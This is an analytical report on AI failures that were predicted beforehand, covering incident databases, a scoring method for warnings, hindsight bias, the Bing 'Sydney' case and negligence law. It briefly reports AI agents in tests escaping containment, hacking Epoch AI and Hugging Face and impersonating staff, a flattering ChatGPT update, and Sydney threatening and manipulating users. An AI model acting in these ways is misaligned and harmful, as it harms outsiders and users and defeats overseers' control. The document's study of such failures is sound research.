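# Which AI failures were predicted beforehand, and why the warnings went unheeded

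## What counts as an AI failure and a warning, and where both are recorded

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered its users, and withdrew it within days. Some testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. In an older case, a face recognition system in China identified a woman as a jaywalker because her picture was on the side of a bus. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) describes that case and mentions nobody who had warned of such a mistake.

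To find out which AI failures somebody described in advance, and why the harm followed anyway, we need evidence of what people said before the event. Most public records of AI failures begin with the harm, so that evidence usually has to come from somewhere else, such as an official inquiry, a court file or a leaked message.

### Failures, deployed systems and warnings

A failure is an event in which an AI system's output or action harmed someone or went against what its maker had said it would do. A program that gets out of a sealed test environment has therefore failed if its maker had said it would stay inside, even if it damages nothing. Misuse also counts. An image generator that makes sexual pictures of real people on request harms them, even though it does what its user asked.

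Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no agreed definition of an AI "incident" as of July 2025. A year later Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, were still comparing competing definitions. The EU's AI Act counts only harm that has occurred. California's SB 53, a law on developers of the most advanced models, also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The choice of definition affects what we can learn about warnings, because a definition that requires harm excludes near misses, and a near miss may be a case in which a warning worked.

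A deployed system is one whose outputs or actions reach people or computers outside the experiment, whether or not anyone sells it as a product. The definition is this wide so that it covers tests that affect outsiders, such as one described in a November 2026 entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms. Trajectory Labs, a firm that builds safety tests, was running AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools) in an evaluation when the agents attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff.

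A warning is a dated statement, made before the failure, that a given system or kind of system would or could fail in a stated way. "AI may cause harm" is too vague to qualify. The number of failures that count as predicted depends heavily on how much vagueness is allowed. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), for example, compared 1,901 incidents with the risks companies had disclosed in filings with the US securities regulator. It matched them by type of risk, so a line in an annual report about inaccurate AI output could match hundreds of unrelated errors. The paper acknowledges that comparing the actual texts would find fewer incidents covered by the disclosures.

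Warnings and the responses to them give four groups of failures:

- Foreseen and handled: a matching warning existed, and the responsible party made a change because of it that prevented or clearly reduced the harm.
- Foreseen but not acted on: a matching warning existed, and no adequate change followed before the harm.
- Foreseeable but missed: no matching warning is on record, but a competent team could have found the problem at reasonable cost with what people knew then.
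- Unforeseeable: no matching warning is on record, and no method available at the time would have found the problem at reasonable cost.

The words "on record" affect how a failure is classified. If an engineer warned of a failure in a memo that nobody outside the company has seen, the failure will look foreseeable but missed, or even unforeseeable.

### Incident databases

McGregor began the AI Incident Database as a spreadsheet in 2018, modeling it on aviation, where American accident investigators file flight data and expert findings on every crash and airlines learn from one another's accidents. The AI database has no investigators, but anyone can submit a link to a published report, usually a news article. Human editors review it and group reports of the same event under one incident number. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident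 Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents in spring 2026. Of the 5,866 submissions behind them, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, most of whom had sent in stories they happened to come across. By mid-November 2026 the incident numbers had reached 1828.

That growth is a poor guide to how often AI fails. The 148 incident numbers added between May and July 2026 include a cluster from Kosovo, added after the database's editor noticed reports of faked media around an election there and searched back through the local press (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

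The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, runs a larger monitor. Software gathers clusters of news articles, and a language model sorts them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. In November 2026 the monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards. This total counts some events more than once. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the software works in a four-day window, so an event that the press covers again weeks later can become several entries.

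Both databases can, in principle, record warnings. The OECD has its hazards, and the AI Incident Database has a separate type of record, the "issue", which *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes as a potential or anticipated harm. But the machine labels make it risky to look up a failure and expect to find an earlier report of the hazard. In the OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny*, the generated summary describes agents of OpenAI and Anthropic breaching outside companies' systems, yet the generated explanation on the same page classes the event as a hazard on the grounds that no harm had occurred.

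An ordinary incident entry isn't much more helpful. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) lists the fields in the AI Incident Database: a number, a title, a description, a date, and the alleged deployer, developer and harmed parties. There is no field for an earlier warning or for the person who gave it. A warning appears only if a journalist found it and put it in the article.

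### What the entries leave out about causes

Researchers who have tried to learn from these databases report a similar difficulty in finding the causes of failures. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) reviewed 962 incidents and 4,743 reports from the AI Incident Database. They accept the criticism that press reports rarely contain enough technical detail to help a developer avoid the same mistake. The database's editors had tried to fill the gap by tagging public replies from the organisations responsible, but only 48 incidents had one, and a reply could be no more than an acknowledgement that the incident had happened.

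Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that investigating an incident involving an AI agent requires logs of what the agent did, details of the system, and information about the tools the agent could use. The public databases have none of these. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that the AI Incident Database offers optional schemes for classifying causes, but according to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of the database's classification schemes to the whole collection.

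Researchers can add causes themselves, with mixed results. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children, and its coders assigned each incident the single failure closest to the harm. Their agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the usual threshold for firm conclusions. The coding rule is a more serious limitation for anyone looking for warnings, because it leaves out earlier failures. If the failure closest to the harm was a chatbot's reply to a teenager, for example, the coding would omit a tester's objection that was ignored months earlier.

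There is some evidence that concern inside companies is more common than the databases show. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) combines 874 incidents from the AI Incident Database with 16 interviews and a survey of 86 practitioners who build software on ready-made models. The developers were generally well aware of how AI can fail, but their precautions were often inadequate, especially when preparing a project and choosing a model. However, general awareness recalled in an interview does not amount to a dated statement about a particular system.

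### Where warnings do appear

Some warnings come from a red team, a group a developer asks to attack or misuse a system before release to find its faults. The public mostly learns of their findings through the system card, the developer's published report on a model's tests, known faults and safeguards. System cards are useful evidence because they have a date and typically come out with the model. A fault described there is a warning about what the model may do later. But the developer decides what goes in the card and seldom says there who argued for a delay.

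METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* shows the effect of that discretion. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post, 18 from METR's own tests, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Anthropic's large share may reflect little more than how much it publishes. METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not catch or report. The list describes what agents did and includes little on whether anyone expected it, though it can serve as a warning about later agents of the same kind.

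After a failure, the responsible organisation may publish a post-mortem, a report on what went wrong and why. Post-mortems can contain admissions that outsiders could not have obtained. They also fix the explanation early, and that explanation determines which earlier warnings look relevant. In 2026 Anthropic investigated cases in which its Claude models had acted on real systems during tests. MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) reports that the company faulted the test, in which Claude was told it had no internet access but was connected to the live internet. Tim Hua, an outside researcher, had disputed the company's earlier framing on the day it appeared, arguing that the models had rationalised their actions. A researcher who accepts Anthropic's explanation would look for earlier warnings about careless test design, while one who accepts Hua's would look for warnings about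 the models' reasoning.

Many companies prefer not to write candid accounts of harms and their causes, because a plaintiff's lawyer could use them in a lawsuit (McGregor, 2026, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*). Companies do collect bug reports and user complaints, which can amount to warnings, but they have little reason to publish them.

An outside inquiry can go further, depending on its powers. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers examined how OpenAI's agents had come to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). Transcripts are good evidence of what agents did but not of what staff had feared. A commenter on LessWrong, a discussion site, praised the researchers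 and blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms". METR has been fairly open about the compromises that voluntary access brings. In its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an assessment with several companies, METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it contested only some of the redactions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants future inquiries to have interviews with staff and access to training data.

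Official inquiries that can compel documents and witnesses reveal the most about warnings, because the organisation under investigation cannot leave out a memo just because it is embarrassing. The US National Transportation Safety Board and Australia's royal commissions have such powers. Richards and colleagues cite the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car, in 2018. Another researcher used the public record of that crash, including regulators' reports, to identify 24 sources of risk, some of them organisational and cultural. Most incidents in the AI Incident Database have no investigation report of this kind. A legislative hearing is less effective when the witness comes by invitation, as METR's president did for *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026).

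New reporting laws may not help the public much. The EU's AI Act and SB 53 provide for reporting certain serious incidents to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues find no requirement to publish those reports.

Internal messages also often become public through lawsuits, because each side can demand relevant records from the other before trial. But a complaint contains only one party's allegations, and its lawyers quote the most alarming message they have, perhaps without the reply that dealt with the concern. If the parties settle, much of the remaining evidence may never become public.

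Leaked messages have a similar weakness, because the leaker chooses which ones to release. An outsider can rarely tell whether a message was one of three warnings or three hundred. The messages are still valuable because people wrote them before anyone knew the outcome, often with a name and a date attached.

### Which failures leave a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. The harm must be detectable; someone must recognise AI as the cause; a record must be made and survive; the record must reach someone who reports it; the database must pick up the report; and the event must fit the database's definition. Because losses compound at each stage, only one harm in 64 would reach the database if every filter let through half the cases (an invented figure). A viral chatbot reply in the United States passes easily, but a credit-scoring model that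 quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably does not.

For a warning to be known, somebody must also have written it down, and an inquiry, lawsuit or leak must have made it public. Inquiries, lawsuits and leaks are more likely when there was a warning to expose, because an employee whom managers ignored has a reason to talk to a journalist, and a plaintiff with an incriminating memo has a reason to sue. Suppose that 30 of 100 failures had a prior warning, and that internal documents come out in 10 of those 30 cases but in only 7 of the other 70. Someone who studied only the 17 failures with public documents would find warnings in 10 of them, or 59 per cent, when the true share was 30 per cent. Someone who relied on the databases would find hardly any warnings and underestimate the share.

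Failures that a warning prevented are even harder to find, because without harm there is usually no news story. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of 9,705 news articles about AI incidents, covers responses visible in the media and notes that it cannot count repairs that companies make privately. The AI Incident Database accepts near harms but does not label them consistently, so *The Law of Stop* (2026) could not establish what share of the database's entries were near harms. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for reporting near misses in AI. Public cases therefore probably overstate how often organisations ignore warnings, by an unknown amount. A near-miss system would provide examples of warnings that worked, but it probably would not show how often organisations ignore warnings. NASA has long collected voluntary reports from aviation, and it states that they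 cannot show how often the reported types of events occur.

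## How to tell whether a failure was predicted

When an old memo or forum post turns up after an AI system has failed, people tend to read it as a prediction. To check whether it was one, we can describe the failure, date the warning, find out who received it, and then compare the warning with the failure point by point. The comparison comes last because the other steps are hard to do fairly once we have decided that the two match.

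The description of the failure should not use the warning's words. Suppose a tester wrote that a chatbot was "unstable", and an investigator later writes that the chatbot "became unstable" and insulted a customer. The two texts may agree only because the investigator picked up the tester's word. Accounts of the failure written before the warning became public are the safest to use.

The warning then needs a date, preferably from the document itself rather than from someone's memory of saying it. A statement made after the first harm can only count as a warning about later harm.

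Who receives a warning doesn't affect how well it matches the failure. But a message to the head of a product and a post on a customer forum are very different evidence of what the company knew, even if their text is the same. We also need to know who received a warning to trace it through the five steps from noticing a problem to fixing it.

### Scoring the match

The match score gives a warning 0, 1 or 2 points on each of five aspects, for a maximum of 10.

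| Aspect | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | No cause, or the wrong one | A trigger, or part of the cause | The cause that later evidence supports |
| System | AI in general | The same kind of system, or an earlier version | The system that failed |
| Setting | None, or a different one | Partly similar users and conditions | The same kind of users and conditions |
| Consequence | A different harm, or harm in general | The broad type of harm | The particular harm |
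| Implied remedy | None, or one that would not have helped | A general response, such as delay or more testing | A specific change that would have prevented or clearly reduced the harm |

Suppose a hypothetical hiring tool marks down graduates of women's colleges because it learned from the records of a mostly male workforce. The warning "AI may be biased" would score only 1 point, for naming the broad type of harm. It doesn't mention hiring or past records, nobody could have used it to fix the tool, and no future event could show it to be wrong. The warning "this tool will mark down women because we trained it on our past hires" would score 8 or more.

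Judges who give a warning a numerical score, instead of relying on a general impression, have to say which parts of it match the failure, and they can see where they disagree. Scoring also makes it harder to treat a vague warning as precise just because the failure was shocking.

The main objection is that adding up the points treats the five aspects as equally important when they aren't. A user who reports that a medical chatbot recommends dangerous doses may know nothing about the cause or the remedy, and so lose up to 4 points, yet the report is enough for the developer to start investigating. The aspects also overlap, since someone who understands the mechanism can often suggest the remedy. And two careful people might easily disagree about whether a warning scores a 6 or a 7. It is therefore better to give the five separate scores along with the total, and to treat the total as rough.

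The score also leaves out how believable the warning was at the time. A lucky guess can match perfectly.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Anyone who scores a warning after the failure knows the outcome, and that knowledge affects the judgment. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975) describes three experiments on this effect with students in Israel.

In the first, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One group did not learn how the event ended. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that gave a different outcome as the true one, which was false for three of the groups. In one run, students who did not know the ending gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8 per cent. Those who read that the British had won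 gave it 57.2 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events. In every one, students rated an outcome as more likely if they had read that it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed that the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 for those who believed that the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 for those who didn't know the ending. A tester's remark about a chatbot's tone could likewise seem more important once the chatbot has insulted somebody.

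Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. In the second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still gave that outcome 9.2 points more than students who did not know it had given. In the third, 94 students guessed how other students had answered, and those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who did not. This last task is close to what an investigator does when deciding what a company's managers should have seen.

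Fischhoff also reports a study in which people estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Mao, before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When later asked to recall their estimates, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. An engineer who sincerely remembers predicting a failure may be making the same mistake, which is a good reason to insist on a dated document.

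FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the 1975 experiments and two failed ones. The successful attempt, from 2021, had 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which is fairly large for psychology. The failed attempts, from 2024 and 2025, also looked at symptoms of depression. Fischhoff's exact figures are therefore uncertain. But researchers have found hindsight bias in many other experiments and in real settings, so an investigator should still expect it.

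Outcome bias is a different error that affects how we rate the quality of a decision, even when we know the exact odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 American students to rate medical decisions from -3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose to perform a heart operation on a man of 55. It would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and -0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, success added 0.70 to the rating.

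The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but showed the bias anyway. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports the same bias in a repeat of this experiment with 692 people online.

Baron and Hershey point out that when we don't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result can be fair evidence of a bad decision. This often applies to AI companies, which seldom publish their internal discussions. But once those documents are public, the harm adds little evidence about the decision. If a company released a model after a tester had estimated the risk of a certain failure at 2 per cent, we should ask whether 2 per cent was an acceptable risk, and the answer is the same whether or not the failure happened.

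### Two safeguards

People can't decide to ignore an outcome they know, so judges who never learned it are better. An investigator can remove the names and dates from a warning and give it to the judges with a list of five or six failures, only one of which occurred. If they can't pick out the right one, the warning was vaguer than it looks in hindsight. They can also estimate how likely each failure was, much as Fischhoff's uninformed group did. Such judges are hard to find for famous failures. The next best option is to have several people score the warning separately, though they may all share the same bias.

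The other safeguard is to search for warnings of failures that did not happen, and for statements by informed people that the system was ready. Such a warning was a false alarm if nobody did anything to prevent the failure. If eleven testers each worry about a different fault, one of them will look prescient almost whatever happens. Their manager, who has eleven memos and no way of knowing which one will matter, is in a much harder position than a later reader who sees only the right one. This search needs as much effort as the search for warnings that matched the failure, but it rarely gets it, because journalists and lawyers have little use for a memo about something that didn't happen.

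### A worked case: Microsoft's Bing chatbot

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft announced a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot built on OpenAI technology, and it soon began admitting people from a waiting list. By 15 February Willison (2023), in *Bing*, had called the new Bing possibly one of the most "hilariously inappropriate" uses of AI so far, under a headline that quotes the chatbot saying "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, had a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot said it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Roose felt "deeply unsettled", according to Mollman (2023), in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing*.

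According to these accounts, a search chatbot threatened members of the public or tried to manipulate them, especially in long or provocative conversations, which its maker did not intend. The warning probably did not influence this description of the failure, because both articles appeared before 20 February, when the older forum post began to attract attention.

Deepa Gupta, a user in India, posted the complaint on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, almost eleven weeks before the announcement. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) reports Gupta's complaint that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney "became rude" after a comparison with a robot named Sofia. When Gupta mentioned reporting it, the chatbot allegedly answered that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed".

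Mollman's magazine, Fortune, could not confirm that the replies were authentic. Microsoft did confirm that Sydney was a forerunner of the new Bing and that the company had tested the feature in India. Willison (2023) notes in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* that the post came a week before the launch of ChatGPT. He adds that Microsoft's forum has since gone offline, though an archived copy survives. The early date makes a hoax less likely, because somebody who invented the replies in November would have had to guess the style that users saw in February.

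The only person at Microsoft known to have read a complaint was a customer service representative, who asked whether it was "regarding a Bing issue", Semafor reports. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Microsoft's web services, wrote in February that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that the team had apparently missed some cases.

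Some evidence suggests that similar complaints reached more senior people. More than a year after the conversation with Sydney, Roose (2024) reported in the New York Times an account from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Kokotajlo had heard that the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of Microsoft and OpenAI, learned of the Indian tests through a series of reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft says its process for reviewing models before release dates from 2021. Kokotajlo's account is second-hand, and it doesn't show that Gupta's post was among the reports.

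The post scores best on consequence and setting. It describes a chatbot that belittled and tried to intimidate a user, and the chatbot in the public preview did the same, which supports a 2 for consequence. A judge who counted only Roose's conversation as the failure would probably give a 1, because the post doesn't describe a declaration of love. The judges should therefore agree on what the failure was before they start scoring. The setting also earns a 2, because in both cases a member of the public provoked a Bing chat feature while trying it out, and Microsoft was still testing the feature.

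Fair judges could differ on the score for mechanism. Jordi Ribas, who ran search and AI at Microsoft, said very long sessions had confused the underlying model. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, added that the more a user teases the model towards fantasy, the further it drifts from reality. Gupta described a provocation but offered no cause and didn't mention the length of the conversation. A strict judge would give 0, but 1 seems fairer because provocation was part of Microsoft's own explanation.

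The dispute over which system Microsoft tested in India is factual. Microsoft's spokesperson said that the Indian tests began in late 2020 and used "earlier models". GeekWire reported that Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that the February preview ran on an early version of GPT-4. When Roose reported Kokotajlo's claim that Microsoft had tried GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the safety board's approval, a Microsoft spokesman at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. An early version of the article, carried by the NZ Herald, includes the denial. After publication, Microsoft reversed itself and told Roose that Bing had run "a small flight", meaning a limited trial, that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. The board had not reviewed the trial beforehand, though it approved it later.

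So the chatbot that insulted Gupta may have used the same family of model as the February preview, or an older one. A judge could give a score of 2, arguing that Sydney was the same product throughout, but a 1 is safer without evidence of which model wrote the replies. Someone who had read only the early version of Roose's article would have had much less reason to consider a 2.

Gupta barely suggests a remedy in the post. Microsoft's main response in February was to cap the number of exchanges in a conversation, and nothing in the post suggests that. Another forum user wrote that the bot "either needs to be removed or fixed completely", which would earn 1 point as a general response. But Semafor doesn't date that comment, so a strict judge would leave it out.

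| Aspect | Lowest fair score | Best estimate | Highest fair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| System | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Setting | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Consequence | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Implied remedy | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Even the lowest total is far above what "chatbots can misbehave" would score. Most of the lost points are for things a customer could not have known, such as the cause and the right fix. Microsoft had the conversation logs and the engineers to look for both.

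Before February, the more familiar worry about chatbots was that they get facts wrong. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in December that nobody should rely on ChatGPT for anything important. A research director at Meta had noted in 2022 that language models can produce authentic-looking but inaccurate text. These warnings were right too, because Microsoft's demonstration of the new Bing was full of errors. But a team that followed them would have checked the chatbot's facts rather than its tone.

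We also don't know how many other complaints the Indian tests produced. If there were thousands, it would be less surprising that one about rudeness was overlooked. Semafor's reporter thought executives could be forgiven for missing a few forum posts, but argued that they should have expected trouble anyway, since Microsoft had withdrawn an earlier chatbot, Tay, in 2016 after it posted racist messages. That criticism concerns Microsoft's general preparation and would apply even if Gupta had never written.

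### Microsoft's answers

Shortly after the two-hour conversation, Scott told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Scott may not have known about the forum post, which had not yet become news. His remark could be literally true, because Gupta found the problem in a live test, not a laboratory. But that much smaller trial had already produced the same kind of reply, so the remark doesn't show that Microsoft needed a worldwide preview to find the problem. The best defence of Scott's view is that a preview with testers in more than 169 countries can show how common a fault is, which a few complaints can't. Microsoft could still have searched the Indian logs for similar replies first.

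Microsoft's other answer was that what it learned from the early tests had "helped to inform" the new Bing. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had spent months adjusting its models to fix the aggressive replies, but the only support it quotes is a spokesperson's general statement about learning from feedback and continuing to tune the system. Months of work on these complaints is hard to reconcile with Parakhin's belief that there had been none, unless the people doing the work never told Parakhin. Neither statement identifies a change that Microsoft made before February because a user had reported hostile replies.

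### Did OpenAI warn Microsoft?

In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to slow down. Several outlets repeated the story. HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency centre, reported that OpenAI had warned of the "perils of rushing" to integrate its technology "without training it more". Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* says OpenAI was concerned about "inaccurate or bizarre" responses. These accounts all go back to the Journal's report, so they don't independently confirm it. Neowin notes that the Journal relied on unnamed sources.

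The date of the warning is also imprecise. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* puts it earlier in 2023, which would be at most about five weeks before the announcement. The wording became public four months after the failure, when Sydney's behavior was already well known. OpenAI's staff may well have used the word "bizarre" in January. But they may instead have expressed a broader worry about quality, which the sources remembered differently once they knew what had happened, much as people misremembered their forecasts about Nixon.

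Taken at face value, OpenAI's reported warning would score about 7: 2 each for system and setting, and 1 each for mechanism (too little training), consequence ("inaccurate or bizarre" covers two quite different faults) and remedy (delay and more training). That is higher than the score for Gupta's forum post, but the evidence is much weaker because OpenAI's warning has no public text or date, while Gupta's post has both.

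Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Wired that the company had not launched Sydney with GPT-4 straight away because "we had to do a lot of work to build a safety harness". This suggests that Microsoft took some risks seriously before the launch, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI asked for more time or what faults OpenAI had in mind. The original message, if there was one, could show both.

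## Sorting failures into four groups and finding where a warning stopped

Once we know how well a warning matches a failure, three questions are enough to put the failure in one of the four groups:

1. Was there a matching warning?
2. If there was, did the responsible party make a change because of it that prevented or clearly reduced the harm? If so, the failure was foreseen and handled. If not, it was foreseen but not acted on.
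3. If there was no matching warning, could a competent team have found the problem at reasonable cost with what people knew then? If so, the failure was foreseeable but missed. If not, it was unforeseeable.

A warning can count as matching a failure if it scores at least 5 out of 10 on the match score, with at least 1 point each for system and consequence. The cut-off of 5 is arbitrary, so the sorter should flag any case whose best warning scores between 4 and 6.

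The forum post about Microsoft's Sydney chatbot is one of these borderline cases. Its lowest fair score was 5, and no public account describes a change Microsoft made because of the post before February 2023. The failure therefore counts as foreseen but not acted on. With a cut-off of 6, a judge would go on to the third question and probably choose "foreseeable but missed", since Microsoft could have searched the logs of its Indian tests.

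The words "because of it" exclude a case from both "foreseen" groups if a company removed the fault by accident while rewriting its software, since the warning had no effect. A change that came soon after a warning is weak evidence that the warning caused it, and a work order that cites the warning is much better evidence.

The name "foreseen but not acted on" can be harsh, because the group includes companies that spent months on a fix that didn't work. To separate them from companies where nobody read the warning, we need to know how far each warning got.

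### Foreseen in kind but not in form

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* includes a 2025 incident at a high school near Baltimore, where a weapons detection system mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun and armed police handcuffed the student. Somebody had surely warned that such detectors raise false alarms, though probably nobody had mentioned chips. The paper calls the model's error ordinary and attributes the severity of the incident to the escalation procedure around it. A general warning about false alarms would have been reason enough to improve that procedure.

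Courts have had to decide how finely to describe a harm in negligence cases, where a careless party has to pay for only some of the results. The best-known test comes from the Privy Council's decision in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), usually called *The Wagon Mound* after the ship. Furnace oil carelessly spilled from the ship spread to a wharf, where falling molten metal set fire to floating cotton waste. The oil then caught fire, and the wharf burned. The trial judge found that the defendant could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water.

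Under an older decision, *Polemis*, a careless party was liable for every direct consequence, however unlikely. The Privy Council rejected that rule and held that a careless party is liable only for the kind of damage that a reasonable person should have foreseen, so the defendant was not liable in negligence for the fire. The Privy Council also wrote that "after the event even a fool is wise," which describes the problem of hindsight.

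The House of Lords decided *Hughes v Lord Advocate* two years later, in 1963. Post Office workmen in Edinburgh had gone for tea, leaving an open manhole under a tent with lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore, and one, aged eight, tripped over a lamp, which fell into the hole. Paraffin vapour exploded and burned him severely. Experts thought such an explosion very improbable, and the Scottish courts rejected his claim because nobody could have foreseen it. All five judges in the House of Lords disagreed, because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable. Lord Jenkins found the distinction between burning and explosion "too fine to warrant acceptance".

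Both results depend on how broadly the judges described the harm. The oil had also fouled the dock's slipways, so the fire might have counted as foreseeable if the Privy Council had asked about "damage to the dock from spilled oil". The boy would have lost his case if the House of Lords had asked about "injury from exploding vapour". Oxford University Press's *Chapter 8 Outline answers to essay questions* makes the same point in a model answer for law students.

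For AI failures, I would therefore also check whether a warning that got the details wrong named the same kind of harm, and whether the response it called for would have prevented the actual failure. The lamp case passes both checks, because closing the manhole or leaving a watchman would have prevented the explosion as well as an ordinary burn. The oil case shows why the second check isn't enough by itself. A complaint about dirty slipways was also a reason not to spill oil, but a shipowner might sensibly spend little to avoid dirty slipways and a great deal to avoid a fire.

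A warning can match a failure even if it underestimated the scale of the harm. Lord Reid said in *Hughes* that a defendant is liable for damage of a foreseeable kind even when it is much greater than anyone could have foreseen. When a small change in the description would move a failure to another group, the sorter should record both groups.

Negligence law is less helpful for separating failures that somebody predicted from those that somebody should have predicted. The boy in Edinburgh didn't have to show that anyone had warned the Post Office, since a careful person would have seen the danger without a warning. A company could likewise be liable for not acting on a predicted failure or for missing a foreseeable one.

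European law on AI also relies on foreseeability. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that one could reasonably expect from human behavior or from interaction with other systems, including AI systems. A failure can therefore be foreseeable even if it results from a use the provider did not intend. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of Article 9, providers of high-risk systems will have to evaluate the risks of such misuse, but only those they can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information.

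The definition leaves open how precisely a provider must foresee the misuse. The maker of a homework chatbot may expect pupils to ask it for medical advice without expecting the particular question that leads to harm. Expecting such requests would be enough under the reasoning in *Hughes*, but British decisions do not bind EU courts.

### Warnings that never reached the maker

Suppose researchers publish a paper showing that a certain kind of model reveals private information from its training data. A company unaware of the paper then releases such a model, and it reveals customers' addresses. This failure counts as foreseen but not acted on because a matching warning existed, even though nobody at the company foresaw it.

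It is better to count a warning even if the company never received it, and to record separately who knew of it, although this may seem unfair to the company. If only the warnings it received counted, a company could improve its record by not reading research.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), on liability for defective products, similarly lets a maker escape liability by proving that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow the defect to be discovered. "Objective" refers to what was known in general, not to what the company's own engineers had read. The directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The relevant knowledge includes what becomes known while the maker still controls the product, for example by updating it. A paper published after the launch can therefore count against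 a maker that keeps running the system unchanged.

Researchers publish so much about the faults of AI that a diligent search might find a warning for almost any failure. The cut-off excludes vague warnings, but it would still count a precise one in a thesis that hardly anyone read. Whoever sorts the failures should therefore note where each warning appeared and whether a competent team would have looked there. If a competent team would not have looked there, someone still foresaw the failure, but the warning is poor evidence of carelessness.

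### The five steps from warning to fix

A warning prevents harm only if someone notices the problem and tells a person who can act on it. That person must then accept that it is serious, the organisation must act, and the fix must work. A failure at each step leaves different evidence.

| Step | Evidence that the process stopped there |
|---|---|
| Noticed | Logs, test results or complaints show signs of the problem, but nobody is on record as recognising it |
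| Passed on | A dated warning exists, but it never reached anyone who could change or delay the system |
| Accepted as serious | Someone with that power received the warning and disputed it or rated it as minor |
| Acted on | Someone with that power agreed that the problem was serious, but no change followed before the harm |
| Fixed | A change followed, but the failure happened anyway |

If the process stopped at the first step, nobody noticed the problem, so nobody could warn of it. The failure was then either foreseeable but missed or unforeseeable. Unread logs full of the same error are strong evidence that it was foreseeable.

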